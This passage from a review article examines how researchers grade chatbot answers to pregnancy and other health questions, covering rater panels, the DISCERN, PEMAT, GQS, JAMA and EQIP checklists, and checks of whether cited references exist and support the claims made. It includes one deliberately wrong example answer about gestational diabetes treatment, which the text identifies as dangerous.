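The 93% figure applies to a patient who asks three times and can recognise the best answer, which a patient without medical training can't do. For someone who asks once, 61% is the closest estimate of the chance of getting a sound answer. The drop from 47% to 25% also shows that the reviewer rated some answers satisfactory even though they contained misinformation. According to Antelo, some of the misinformation concerned diagnosis, and some concerned treatment and departed only in minor ways from standard care.

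ChatGPT seems to have got many of the questions right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If every answer had a separate 61% chance of being sound, all three answers would be sound for 0.61³ = 23% of questions, close to the 25% the study found. If the failures had come from a few hard questions that ChatGPT always got wrong, more questions would have been answered well every time. This is only a rough check, because the study had 28 questions.

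### Panels that score accuracy, completeness and safety

Several panels have scored these three qualities separately. In an early study, *Evaluating the validity of ChatGPT responses on common obstetric issues*, Peled, Sela and colleagues (2024) chose 15 common questions and asked two native English-speaking women to put them in their own words. They invited 42 obstetrics and gynaecology experts from different countries to rate ChatGPT's answers, and 20 responded.

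Balcı, Akdemir and Yıldırım (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Pregnancy Counseling Feasible?*, used nearly the same design in Turkish. They put 15 questions to GPT-4 in March 2024, invited 30 specialists to rate the answers, and recruited the first 20 who replied. The raters knew ChatGPT had written the answers.

In *Assessing the Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT Responses* (Haydamous, Diab and Amro, 2026), five maternal-fetal medicine specialists rated GPT-4's answers to questions about pre-eclampsia. The questions came from guidelines, patient forums and prenatal education material. This is another conference abstract, and it does not give the number of questions or any measure of rater agreement.

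Keyif and colleagues used the largest panel, with 75 specialists comparing ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4.0 and Gemini in a paper published in February 2026. *AI Models in Obstetrics*, a summary for doctors from Omnicuris, reports that ChatGPT-4.0 did best in almost every respect, ChatGPT-3.5 consistently scored lowest, and the specialists' ratings were highly consistent. The summary gives no score for completeness or safety.

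| Study | Model | Raters | Accuracy | Completeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peled and colleagues | ChatGPT (published 2024) | 20 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Balcı and colleagues | GPT-4 (tested March 2024) | 20 | 4.27 | 3.85 | 3.78 |
| Keyif and colleagues, from Omnicuris | ChatGPT-4.0 (published 2026) | 75 | 4.35 (median) | Not given | Not given |
| Haydamous and colleagues | GPT-4 (published 2026) | 5 | 4.60 | 4.29 | 4.43 |

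The three panels that scored all three qualities each rated accuracy highest, with completeness 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. Even a gap this small can greatly change how many answers pass. In the study by Peled and colleagues, answers to 12 of the 15 questions averaged at least 4 for accuracy, but only seven did for completeness.

Like the headline figures above, the pass rates are hard to compare between studies. In the Turkish paper, Balcı and colleagues reported 69.2% positive ratings for completeness, while Peled and colleagues had earlier reported 46.7%, even though the mean scores were almost the same. This is probably because Balcı and colleagues counted individual specialists' ratings of 4 or 5, while Peled and colleagues counted questions whose average rating reached 4. The Turkish paper also gives an overall mean of 4.1, which is too high, since the three scores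 in the table average 3.97.

The prompt may have lowered the Turkish completeness score. The researchers told ChatGPT to give "a short, clear, and understandable answer" to every question, which patients don't usually do, and a short answer has less room for warning signs.

The Turkish scores varied by subject. The answer about sleeping positions averaged 4.5, and 95% of the specialists gave it at least 4. The answers about over-the-counter painkillers and about waters breaking averaged 3.5, and only 48% of the specialists gave the painkiller answer at least 4. The headache answer scored 4.1. But a person at 32 weeks who asks what to take for a headache needs both the headache advice and the painkiller advice to be right, so the headache score is a poor guide to how well ChatGPT would handle that question.

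Newer models seem to have improved mainly in completeness. In *Comparing Artificial Intelligence and Obstetrics Residents in Answering Standardized Patient Questions*, two faculty members scored replies to 24 questions about gestational diabetes. Accuracy hardly differed between the chatbots, at 4.67 for GPT-3.5, 4.69 for GPT-4o and 4.81 for DeepSeek V3. Completeness rose from 2.83 for GPT-3.5 to 4.00 for GPT-4o and 4.75 for DeepSeek V3. The eight residents, doctors training in obstetrics, scored 3.64 for accuracy and 2.05 for completeness.

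### One standard per country, in four languages

Most of these panels relied on the raters' own judgement. De Vries, Baud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing perinatal health patient information through ChatGPT*, gave their raters a written standard. The study covered ten nutrition subtopics, such as soft cheese and folic acid, and ten warning signs, such as bleeding in the third trimester. For each subtopic, two experts picked out the key elements of a national guideline. Eight raters then compared ChatGPT-4's answers in English, French, German and Dutch with the key elements for each language. The researchers found no German-language standard for the warning signs, so they tested those only in English, French and Dutch.

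An answer scored 5 on the scale if it gave all the key elements correctly, 4 if it gave the main ones, and 3 if it came close to the main element without stating it. It scored 2 if it lacked key elements but would not lead directly to harm, and 1 if it could cause harm when a patient followed it literally.

The raters agreed much more than in the GPT-4o study. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reflects how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers rather than the raters. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 for nutrition and from 0.83 to 0.95 for warning signs, where 1 is perfect. These values can't be compared directly with kappa, and the two experts who picked the key elements were also among the raters. Still, it makes sense that people agree more when they check an answer against a list than when each decides alone what "comprehensive" means.

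Overall accuracy was 83–89% for nutrition, depending on the language, and 96–98% for warning signs. The researchers calculated these percentages by dividing the total score by the maximum possible, so they don't show what share of answers were correct. A chatbot that scored 1 out of 5 on every answer would still get 20%. The nutrition result is equivalent to an average of 4.15 to 4.45 out of 5. The lower end of the warning-sign range looks too high, because two of the nine Dutch answers had a median score of 3, so the Dutch total should be about 93% at most.

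De Vries and colleagues tested the effect of wording by asking both "Is it dangerous to…" and "Is it safe to…" about each food. The median score changed for two of the ten nutrition subtopics in English and French and for four in Dutch, never by more than one point. Two of the four Dutch changes were for supplements, where one question asked whether a woman needs the supplement and the other asked how much to take. Comparing these answers reveals little about the effect of wording because the questions ask for different information.

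Scores changed by one point at most, but the answers about smoked salmon differed in an important way. When asked whether smoked salmon is dangerous in pregnancy, ChatGPT replied that women could safely eat it in moderation if it came from a reliable source. When asked whether it is safe, ChatGPT advised eating salmon only if it was well cooked. The second reply matches British guidance, which reflects the risk that smoked fish can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage and stillbirth. Yet the median score for smoked salmon was the same under both wordings in all four languages, so it did not reflect the study's best example of a wording effect.

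ChatGPT recommended contacting a health care provider for nine of the ten nutrition subtopics when asked in English or French, six in Dutch and none in German. It always did so for questions about warning signs.

### What makes these answers hard to grade

In the same study, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether a woman in her third trimester who had lost some amniotic fluid should go to the maternity hospital. ChatGPT replied that she should go immediately. In the Netherlands, a woman with a low-risk pregnancy whose waters break after 37 weeks calls her midwife, who examines her at home. The woman goes to hospital if there are signs of infection or if contractions have not started within 24 hours. The raters thought ChatGPT's advice was harmless but potentially confusing for Dutch women. Adding the country to the question did not change the advice.

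De Vries and colleagues rightly present this as a problem of national context, but the question also leaves out how many weeks pregnant the woman is. The third trimester begins at about 28 weeks. If her waters break at 30 weeks, the baby may be born prematurely, and immediate hospital care is the right advice in the Netherlands too. Two raters could reasonably give the same reply different scores if one pictures a woman at 30 weeks and the other pictures one at 39. The best reply would ask how far along she is. The physicians in Draelos and colleagues' study marked chatbots down for failing to ask this about bleeding in pregnancy, but raters using a scale that only checks an answer for key elements can't give credit for a good question.

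An accurate answer can also mislead a woman because of her medical history. Köker and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's answer about when to test for gestational diabetes with the American Diabetes Association's guideline. Both give 24 to 28 weeks, with earlier testing for people at higher risk, so a rater would pass the answer. But a woman who had gestational diabetes in her last pregnancy might still wait until 24 weeks, because the answer doesn't explain what puts someone at higher risk.

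Sometimes the standard for judging answers is in dispute. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) covered a conference presentation by Erick Holder, an obstetrician in San Antonio, who tested ChatGPT-5's advice about acetaminophen in pregnancy, including questions about autism and dosing. The drug's safety in pregnancy had become publicly controversial in the United States. Holder compared the replies with guidance from the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, a US specialist body. On a disputed subject, the score measures how closely a chatbot follows the chosen authority, so readers need to know which one the researchers chose.

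The scale that Arora and colleagues used can also give the higher grade to a less safe answer, because it ranks "accurate but incomplete" second-best, one grade above "mixed correct and incorrect". Suppose one reply to the headache question gives correct advice about painkillers but omits pre-eclampsia, while another tells the person to contact the maternity unit today but overstates how common pre-eclampsia is. The first reply would get the higher grade, although only the second would protect the person who asked.

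A separate safety score may not solve this. Balcı and colleagues defined safety by whether the answer contained potentially harmful information. A reply that leaves out pre-eclampsia contains no such information, so a rater applying the definition literally would call it safe. The scale that de Vries and colleagues used handles this omission better. If the need for a same-day check were the main key element, a reply that did not state it could score no higher than 3, while the reply with the wrong figure could still score 4 or 5.

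## Quality checklists written for leaflets and websites

Researchers must rewrite a scale like de Vries and colleagues' for each subject, because its key elements come from a guideline on that subject. With a published quality checklist, raters answer the same questions about any health text, such as whether it names its sources or uses everyday words, and add up the points. Five checklists are common in chatbot studies: DISCERN, PEMAT, the Global Quality Score, the JAMA benchmark and EQIP. All five are older than ChatGPT and were written for leaflets, other patient documents or websites.

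### What raters look for

*The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) presents DISCERN as a way for patients and others to judge written information about treatment choices. It has 15 questions and an overall rating, each scored from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"). Questions 1 to 8 cover whether a reader can trust the publication, including whether it gives its sources and dates, is balanced, and mentions uncertainty. Questions 9 to 15 cover the treatments, including how each one works, its benefits and risks, and what happens without treatment. Chatbot researchers usually add up all 16 scores, for a total between 16 and 80.

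*DISCERN* (Charnock, Shepperd and colleagues, 1999) tested the form on leaflets from 19 self-help organisations. Agreement on the overall rating (kappa) was 0.53 among the experts who had helped to develop the form, 0.40 among people who provide health information for a living, and 0.23 among members of self-help groups. Patients, the main intended users, agreed about as little as the two specialists who graded GPT-4o's pregnancy answers (0.21). The DISCERN figures are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for ratings that are close.

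*The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) and User's Guide* (Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach, 2013), written for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), sets out a tool for rating how easy a text is to understand and act on. The version for printed material has 17 items on understandability, such as whether the text uses everyday language and informative headings, and seven on actionability, such as whether it breaks an action into explicit steps. Raters agree or disagree with each item, leave out those that don't apply, and calculate the percentage of "agree" ratings in each group. A leaflet with 12 "agree" and three "disagree" ratings for understandability scores 80%.

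According to AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?*, the developers refined the form over four rounds of testing with untrained raters and compared its results with consumer tests. The JAMA benchmark has had much less testing. It comes from an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet* (Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio, 1997), which argued that the standards readers rely on in print should also apply online. *Principles governing AMA Web sites* (Winker, Flanagin and colleagues) lists the four standards the editorial proposed: naming the authors, giving the sources, disclosing ownership and conflicts of interest, and dating the content. Researchers later turned these into a score from 0 to 4.

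The Global Quality Score (GQS) is a single overall rating from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). It comes from a survey of websites about Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The survey also used a separate 107-point instrument to check what information each site contained, but chatbot studies have adopted only the GQS.

Moult, Franck and Brady developed EQIP (Ensuring Quality Information for Patients) to assess written patient information. Its 20 items cover completeness, clarity and the quality of the writing. A "yes" earns one point and a "partly" earns half a point. The score is the percentage of available points earned on the items that apply.

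These checklists are among the few still in use, out of many. *The quality of health information on the internet*, an editorial, reports that researchers found 47 instruments for rating health websites in 1997 and another 51 four years later, and that none of the 51 had been validated.

### Scoring a correct answer and a wrong one

Suppose someone asks how doctors treat gestational diabetes, high blood sugar that starts or is first detected in pregnancy. A chatbot replies: "Treatment usually starts with changes to your diet and more physical activity, along with regular blood sugar checks. If your levels stay too high, your doctor may offer metformin or insulin." The reply is correct but has no author, date or sources.

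A second chatbot's reply opens with a doctor's name, a date in October 2026 and a statement that the writer owns the site and has no conflicts of interest. It continues: "You can choose insulin or cinnamon capsules. Insulin lowers blood sugar but crosses the placenta and damages the baby's heart. Cinnamon works just as well and causes only mild stomach upset. Experts are still unsure which dose is best." Each claim has a reference, and a dated reference list follows. The advice is dangerous. Insulin does not cross the placenta in meaningful amounts, and cinnamon cannot replace it. A woman who believed the reply might stop taking insulin that she and her baby need.

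| Item | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA: names an author | 0 | 1 |
| JAMA: gives sources | 0 | 1 |
| JAMA: gives a date | 0 | 1 |
| JAMA: discloses ownership and interests | 0 | 1 |
| DISCERN 4: sources are clear | 1 | 5 |
| DISCERN 5: dates are clear | 1 | 5 |
| DISCERN 8: mentions uncertainty | 1 | 5 |
| DISCERN 11: describes the risks of each treatment | 1 | 5 |
| DISCERN 14: shows there is more than one choice | 5 | 5 |

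The correct answer scores 0 out of 4 on the JAMA benchmark and 9 out of 25 on these DISCERN items, while the wrong answer scores 4 and 25. The wrong answer's false claim about the baby's heart raises its DISCERN score, because a text earns a 5 on question 11 if it mentions any risk for each treatment.

An obstetrician would notice the error, but DISCERN has no item for it. The rater could mark the reply down for balance or lower the overall rating, but cutting the overall rating from 5 to 1 takes only four points off a total of up to 80. AHRQ's instructions for PEMAT are even stricter, telling raters not to use anything they already know about the subject.

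Charnock explains in the handbook that people can use DISCERN without specialist knowledge, but that it cannot show whether information is true, because that would require checking other sources. It can only pick up common causes of inaccuracy, such as undated or one-sided information. Some chatbot researchers claim more for it. *Large language models and child mortality*, a study of answers about deaths in children under five, puts DISCERN under the heading "Reliability and accuracy" and describes it as a way to find common forms of misinformation.

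### What a low DISCERN score means

Researchers at a maternity hospital in Shenzhen, China, ran two similar studies. *Evaluation of validity, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots for gestational diabetes* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on 15 patient questions in November 2025. *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four on 20 questions about postpartum depression. Both teams based their questions on Google Trends and had two obstetricians score every answer.

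Each team also tested the chatbots, along with two older models, on 200 multiple-choice questions from medical exams and question banks, asking each question three times. The postpartum depression team did this on 10 January 2026. The table gives average scores for the four chatbots tested both ways.

| Subject and chatbot | Multiple choice | DISCERN (16–80) | EQIP | GQS (1–5) | JAMA (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
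| **Gestational diabetes** | | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5 | 92.2% | 42.5 | 71.7% | 4.00 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.3% | 34.8 | 66.0% | 3.60 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 32.7 | 61.7% | 3.27 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7% | 30.7 | 59.0% | 3.27 | 0 |
| **Postpartum depression** | | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5 | 97.5% | 44.4 | 70.0% | 3.95 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.7% | 36.9 | 62.3% | 3.60 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 35.3 | 62.8% | 3.55 | 0 |
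| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.2% | 33.2 | 59.8% | 3.35 | 0 |

ChatGPT-5 came first on every measure in both studies. The studies share several authors and most of their methods, so the second confirms the first less strongly than an independent study would.

Neither team checked whether the answers to the patient questions were true. Wang and colleagues conclude that chatbots give "generally accurate" information about gestational diabetes, but they base this on the multiple-choice test, in which the chatbots only had to reply with a letter. Even on that test, ChatGPT-5 got 16% of the management and treatment questions wrong. Yang, Liu and colleagues caution that a high exam score does not show that a chatbot can counsel patients safely.

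On the bands that both teams took from earlier research, ChatGPT-5's DISCERN totals were "fair" and the other chatbots' were "poor". But about ten of the 15 gestational diabetes questions are not about treatment, which is the subject of seven DISCERN questions. If an otherwise perfect answer to "What is gestational diabetes?" doesn't discuss treatment and scores 1 on all seven, and 1 each for sources and dates because it gives neither, its total cannot exceed 80 − (9 × 4) = 44. ChatGPT-5 averaged almost exactly that in the two studies.

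The DISCERN handbook lets raters skip a question that doesn't fit, and gives the example of asking about "no treatment" in a publication on labour and birth. Yang, Liu and colleagues instead applied DISCERN to all 20 answers to compare the chatbots on the same scale. That is reasonable for ranking chatbots, but it makes the label "poor" misleading.

The JAMA scores are even less informative about the chatbots. An average of 0.07 means that one of ChatGPT-5's 15 answers earned a single point, and 0.30 means that its 20 answers earned six points in total. Yang, Liu and colleagues explain that an answer scores zero because it lacks authors, sources, dates and disclosures, which does not make it false or useless. Someone using ChatGPT already knows where the answer came from, and a named author would be misleading because no person wrote it. Sources still matter to a reader who wants to check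 a claim.

Statistical tests add little when almost every score is zero, and both papers seem to contain errors in theirs. Wang and colleagues report a significant difference between chatbots on the JAMA benchmark (p = 0.046) but not on the GQS (p = 0.39). They probably swapped the two figures, because one point among 60 answers gives p = 0.39. Yang, Liu and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5 scored significantly higher than Gemini but not significantly higher than Claude or DeepSeek. That can't be right, because Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek all scored zero on every answer.

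### Checklist scores beside accuracy and safety

Two other studies used checklists and also scored the same answers for accuracy or safety, which gives a rough test of what the checklists miss. In *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026) put 20 questions about gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that develops in pregnancy) to five chatbots on 25 November 2025. Two clinicians scored the 100 answers on the GQS and a Chinese version of PEMAT. An obstetrician-gynaecologist then compared each answer with current clinical guidance. None of the answers appeared likely to cause clinical harm, but 19 contained factual errors.

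| Chatbot | Chinese PEMAT (average, 0–24) | GQS (median, 1–5) | Answers with inaccuracies (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.1 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini | 9.4 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 3 | 0 |
| Doubao | 8.7 | 3 | 1 |
| Wenxin Yiyan | 8.5 | 1 | 18 |

Doubao and Wenxin Yiyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, received nearly the same PEMAT scores, although one gave a single inaccurate answer and the other gave 18. This is to be expected, since PEMAT measures understandability and actionability rather than accuracy.

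The GQS did better, ranking GPT-5 first and Wenxin Yiyan last, probably because a clinician can let an error affect an overall impression. But Gemini's median score was 2, meaning "low quality", even though none of its answers contained an inaccuracy. A low GQS score doesn't show whether the problem is errors, dense writing or missing advice.

The chatbots answered in English, and two experts translated the answers into Chinese for scoring, so the PEMAT items on word choice were scored on the translators' wording. GPT-5's score of 11.1 looks low for a maximum of 24. The original PEMAT leaves out items about pictures and tables when a text has none, but Liu and colleagues describe a plain total, in which such items may have counted as zeros.

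The accuracy ratings are also open to question because they came from one doctor, who gave all 20 of Gemini's answers 4 out of 5. Still, the gap between one inaccurate answer and 18 is too large to be due to a doctor being slightly too strict or lenient.

Lv, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education*, tested newer models on questions about heart attacks. In June 2026 they put 25 questions to three chatbots through their public websites. Two cardiologists scored each answer on four checklists without knowing which chatbot had written it. They then compared the answers with US and European guidelines and sorted them into four safety categories.

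| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | ChatGPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN (median) | 46 | 45 | 42 |
| EQIP (median) | 72.2% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| GQS (median) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| JAMA (median) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Incomplete | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Potentially harmful | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude and Gemini each had a median GQS of 5, or "excellent", and they had the same median EQIP score. Yet five of Claude's 25 answers and six of Gemini's were incomplete, incorrect or potentially harmful. Ranking the three chatbots by DISCERN score gave the same order as ranking them by number of correct answers, but with only three chatbots, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

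All the potentially harmful answers were about emergency first aid. The chatbots added instructions for other emergencies, such as treating severe bleeding, the Heimlich manoeuvre for choking, or an adrenaline injection for a severe allergic reaction. Lv and colleagues classed these answers as harmful because they could distract someone from calling an ambulance. Much of the added advice is sound for those other emergencies, so another panel might have judged some of it more leniently.

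The "incorrect" answers may do less harm in practice than the "incomplete" ones. Several of the incorrect answers included the claim that aspirin dissolves a blood clot, when it helps to stop clots from forming or growing. A patient who believes this would probably still take the aspirin. In contrast, an incomplete answer about long-term treatment mentioned aspirin but left out the second anti-clotting drug that patients usually need.

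DISCERN scores could not have identified the dangerous answers. The chatbots scored lower on questions about emergencies and on questions about definitions, which Lv and colleagues attribute to the form's focus on treatment choices. A harmless definition can therefore lose points for the same reason as a harmful first-aid answer.

### What the checklists are good for

Published checklists have some advantages over scales that researchers write for a single study. Anyone can look up the questions, raters can start without preparing a reference standard, and two clinicians usually give similar totals. In the three studies that used DISCERN, the intraclass correlations for the four checklists ranged from 0.79 to 1. But raters can agree more easily on whether a text names an author than on whether its advice is right.

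Checklists also reveal some omissions that an accuracy scale would not. On DISCERN, for example, a reply loses points if it describes a drug's benefits but none of its risks.

The other main argument for checklists, that they make results comparable, is weaker. Within one study, all the chatbots answer the same questions, so differences between their scores are meaningful. Across studies, the mix of questions can affect scores more than the choice of chatbot does, as the calculation for "What is gestational diabetes?" shows. Comparing a chatbot with a hospital leaflet is also unfair, because the leaflet usually carries a publisher's name and a date.

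The checklists also fit conversations badly. A leaflet has to include everything its readers may need, but someone using a chatbot can ask "What are the risks?" in the next message. Raters who score only the first reply count that information as missing.

Like de Vries and colleagues' scale, DISCERN and PEMAT give no credit for asking the reader a question. The closest item is DISCERN's question 3, which rates whether the information is relevant to the reader. One of the handbook's examples of the lowest score is a leaflet on depression drugs that doesn't mention pregnancy, when the reader is pregnant. Raters can apply this item properly only if they know who is asking, but the questions in these studies came without any patient details.

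### Changing a checklist to suit AI answers

Some researchers have tried to fix the checklists. Ghanem, Rouhi and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. Google to Dr. ChatGPT*, rewrote DISCERN for a study of appendicitis. They kept the 16-item format and the maximum score of 80, but added items on accuracy, on whether sources could be verified, and on major errors that could cause harm. Three investigators first read two professional reference texts on appendicitis to have a standard for judging the answers.

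On 9 September 2023 the researchers gave four chatbots the same four prompts. Google's Bard scored 62.3, GPT-4 62.0, GPT-3.5 60.7 and Claude 2 51.3. The new items exposed faults that the original form could have missed. Claude 2 invented sources, which might have earned points under the old rules. It was also the only chatbot that didn't advise people with symptoms to see a doctor.

Each chatbot produced only one conversation, so the scores show how three people rated four texts but are weak evidence of how the chatbots usually perform. They also can't be compared with ordinary DISCERN scores. The difference between GPT-4's 62 in 2023 and ChatGPT 5.5's 42 in 2026 doesn't establish that ChatGPT has become much worse, because the items had changed. The appendicitis prompts also included direct requests for the complications of treatment and for a list of sources, both of which can earn points.

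Accuracy has little weight when it is added into a total score. Accuracy and harmful errors are two of the 16 items in the modified form, so a text that scored 1 on both could still reach 72 out of 80, well above the best score in the study.

Ghanem and colleagues did not test whether their version separates safe answers from unsafe ones, and they call for a validated scoring system for AI answers. Researchers could validate such a system by planting known errors in good answers and measuring how far the scores fall. Counting harmful answers separately, as the heart attack study did, avoids the weighting problem.

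## Checking the sources an answer cites

A rater who uses the JAMA benchmark can give a point for a reference list without opening any of the references. Researchers who open them can check whether each source exists, whether it is a good source, and whether it supports the statement it accompanies. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, make similar distinctions and note that a displayed citation often indicates only that the source exists, and not always reliably.

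A chatbot can answer correctly without citing a good source. For example, it might correctly tell someone who is 32 weeks pregnant that paracetamol is the usual painkiller, but cite an article that doesn't exist, a blog post from a shop that sells painkillers, or a sound article about migraine in men that never mentions pregnancy.

### Does the source exist?

Researchers check whether a cited source exists by searching for it in databases of medical literature. In an early study, *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 for 30 short medical papers on 12 April 2023. Two researchers looked up all 115 references and found that 47% were invented, 46% were real but had details wrong, and 7% were fully correct. The prompt asked for each article's number in the PubMed database, which was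 the detail ChatGPT most often got wrong. Patients can still find a real article with a wrong number if the title is right, so the share of invented references matters more to them than the share that were fully correct.

More than two years later, newer models still invented references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 20 questions about rosacea, a skin condition that reddens the face, between 22 and 24 December 2025. After each answer, they asked for full citations of the sources used. One researcher then searched PubMed and Google Scholar for all 298 references.

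| Chatbot | Questions with references (of 20) | References | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 20 | 152 | 18.2% to 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20 | 103 | 10.0% to 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 43 | 12.5% in one answer, none in the other five |

The ranges cover individual questions, so they don't show the uncertainty in a model's overall rate. ChatGPT gave fewer than eight references per question on average, so a single invented one could change an answer's rate by 13 percentage points. The ranges also seem to leave out answers with no invented references. Uçar and colleagues write that ChatGPT invented references in "several responses", which suggests that it invented none in others. If so, its overall rate could be below 18.2%. They define the rate as a share of all the references a model gave, but they don't report that figure for any of the three models. For Claude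 it was probably about 2%, since 12.5% of one answer's references most likely means one reference in eight.

The models had no web search, so they looked up no sources when writing their answers. A request for the "specific external references used" therefore had no good answer, and declining, as Claude did for 14 questions, was arguably the most honest response. Most patients would never see these references, because the chatbots gave them only when asked. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that chatbots commonly give references only on request.

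Web search largely stops chatbots from inventing sources, but it doesn't ensure that the sources support the answer. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that only 40% to 70% of the web addresses given by models without search were valid. GPT-4 with search did not invent addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that its sources did not support.

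### Is it a good source?

The largest health study of cited sources tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown above ordinary search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations published by OpenAI. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them.

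The researchers compared the pages each overview cited with the top five ordinary results for the same question, because people rarely read further down. The overviews cited only 44.4% of those results, even though overviews with citations averaged 8.5 each. Pages from the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, made up 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the overviews' citations. Pages from WebMD, a commercial health publisher, made up 1.4% of the ordinary results and 2.0% of the citations.

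A program then scored every readable page on six yes-or-no criteria, four from the JAMA benchmark and two from HONcode, a code of conduct for health websites. The ordinary results did better than the cited pages on four criteria, but the differences were small. The largest was for authority, which required a qualified author or reviewer, or a government or academic publisher. On average, 64% of the ordinary results met this criterion, compared with 59% of the cited pages.

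The program agreed with human coders on 84% of judgements, but this was measured on only 29 pages. The researchers had also used those pages to adjust the program's rules, so it may agree less often on new pages. As with the JAMA benchmark alone, a page that meets all six criteria can still be wrong.

Other audits seem to contradict this result. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches on all subjects in March and April 2026 and scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the whole first page of results. But when they compared the overviews with only the top three results, the results averaged 0.75 and the overviews 0.74. With the top five, the gap almost disappeared. The choice of comparison therefore explains much of the disagreement. Overviews cite better sources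 than the first page as a whole, which includes many social media posts, but their sources are no better than the few results people usually read.

### Does the source support the statement?

Grounding means that the source cited for a statement supports it. Researchers can check this by hand. For *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, which causes the penis to curve, two reviewers opened every citation. They recorded separately whether the source was real and whether it contained the information. Some categories covered cases that were not a simple pass or fail, such as a link that led to a different source from the one named, but one that still contained the information.

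Checking citations by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which uses a language model to split an answer into separate medical statements and check whether the cited sources support each one. In an early version of the work, its verdicts matched the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. When GPT-4o answered with web search, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its statements.

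Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement. They treated each paragraph or bullet point in an overview as one statement and compared it only with the pages cited for it. A statement passed if the pages supported at least half of its factual sentences. One statement that failed was an instruction to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was not in any of the cited pages.

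The overviews contained 24,060 statements:

| Type of statement | Share of all statements |
|---|---|
| Cited, and the researchers could check it | 50.6% |
| Factual, with no citation | 20.8% |
| Heading or conversational text | 17.8% |
| Cited, but a page was unreadable and the others gave no support | 10.9% |

HallOumi judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. But HallOumi makes mistakes, so the researchers had people judge 100 statements by hand. HallOumi recognised 51 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (76.1%). It also wrongly passed three of the 33 that they considered unsupported (9.1%). If the true share of supported statements is *p*, HallOumi should pass 76.1% of that share and 9.1% of the rest:

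0.471 = 0.761 × *p* + 0.091 × (1 − *p*)

Solving this gives *p* = 0.567, the published estimate of 56.7%. The correction raises the figure because HallOumi rejected supported statements much more often than it accepted unsupported ones.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%, mainly because the error rates come from only 100 statements. Only one person judged each of those statements, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The estimate may also be too high because of how the researchers handled unreadable pages. If a statement cited two pages and one was unreadable, they counted the statement as supported when the other page supported it, but excluded it when the other page didn't. If none of the excluded statements had support, the estimate would be about ten percentage points lower.

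The 56.7% also excludes factual statements with no citation. If these are included, only about 40% of the factual statements that the researchers could classify had a supporting citation. And 9.4% of overviews cited nothing. This was more common for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), although much of the difference disappeared among short, single questions.

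Xu and colleagues reported far fewer unsupported claims, 11% overall and about 5% in health. Their health figure comes from only 74 overviews, and the trending searches were probably simpler than the HealthBench questions. They also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it up. Agnoli and colleagues used a stricter test, checking whether the source cited beside a statement supported it.

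Even when a small share of claims are unsupported, many answers can contain at least one. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the median overview had 12 claims, and 58% of overviews contained at least one claim that the cited pages did not support.

### Why grounding is not accuracy

The table uses two statements about painkillers at 32 weeks of pregnancy to show that a statement can be true but not grounded, or grounded but false.

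| | Cited page supports it | Cited page does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True:** "Paracetamol is the usual choice" | Cites a guideline that recommends paracetamol | Cites an article about migraine in men |
| **False:** "Ibuprofen is safe" | Cites a shop's blog that calls ibuprofen safe | Cites a guideline that warns against ibuprofen |

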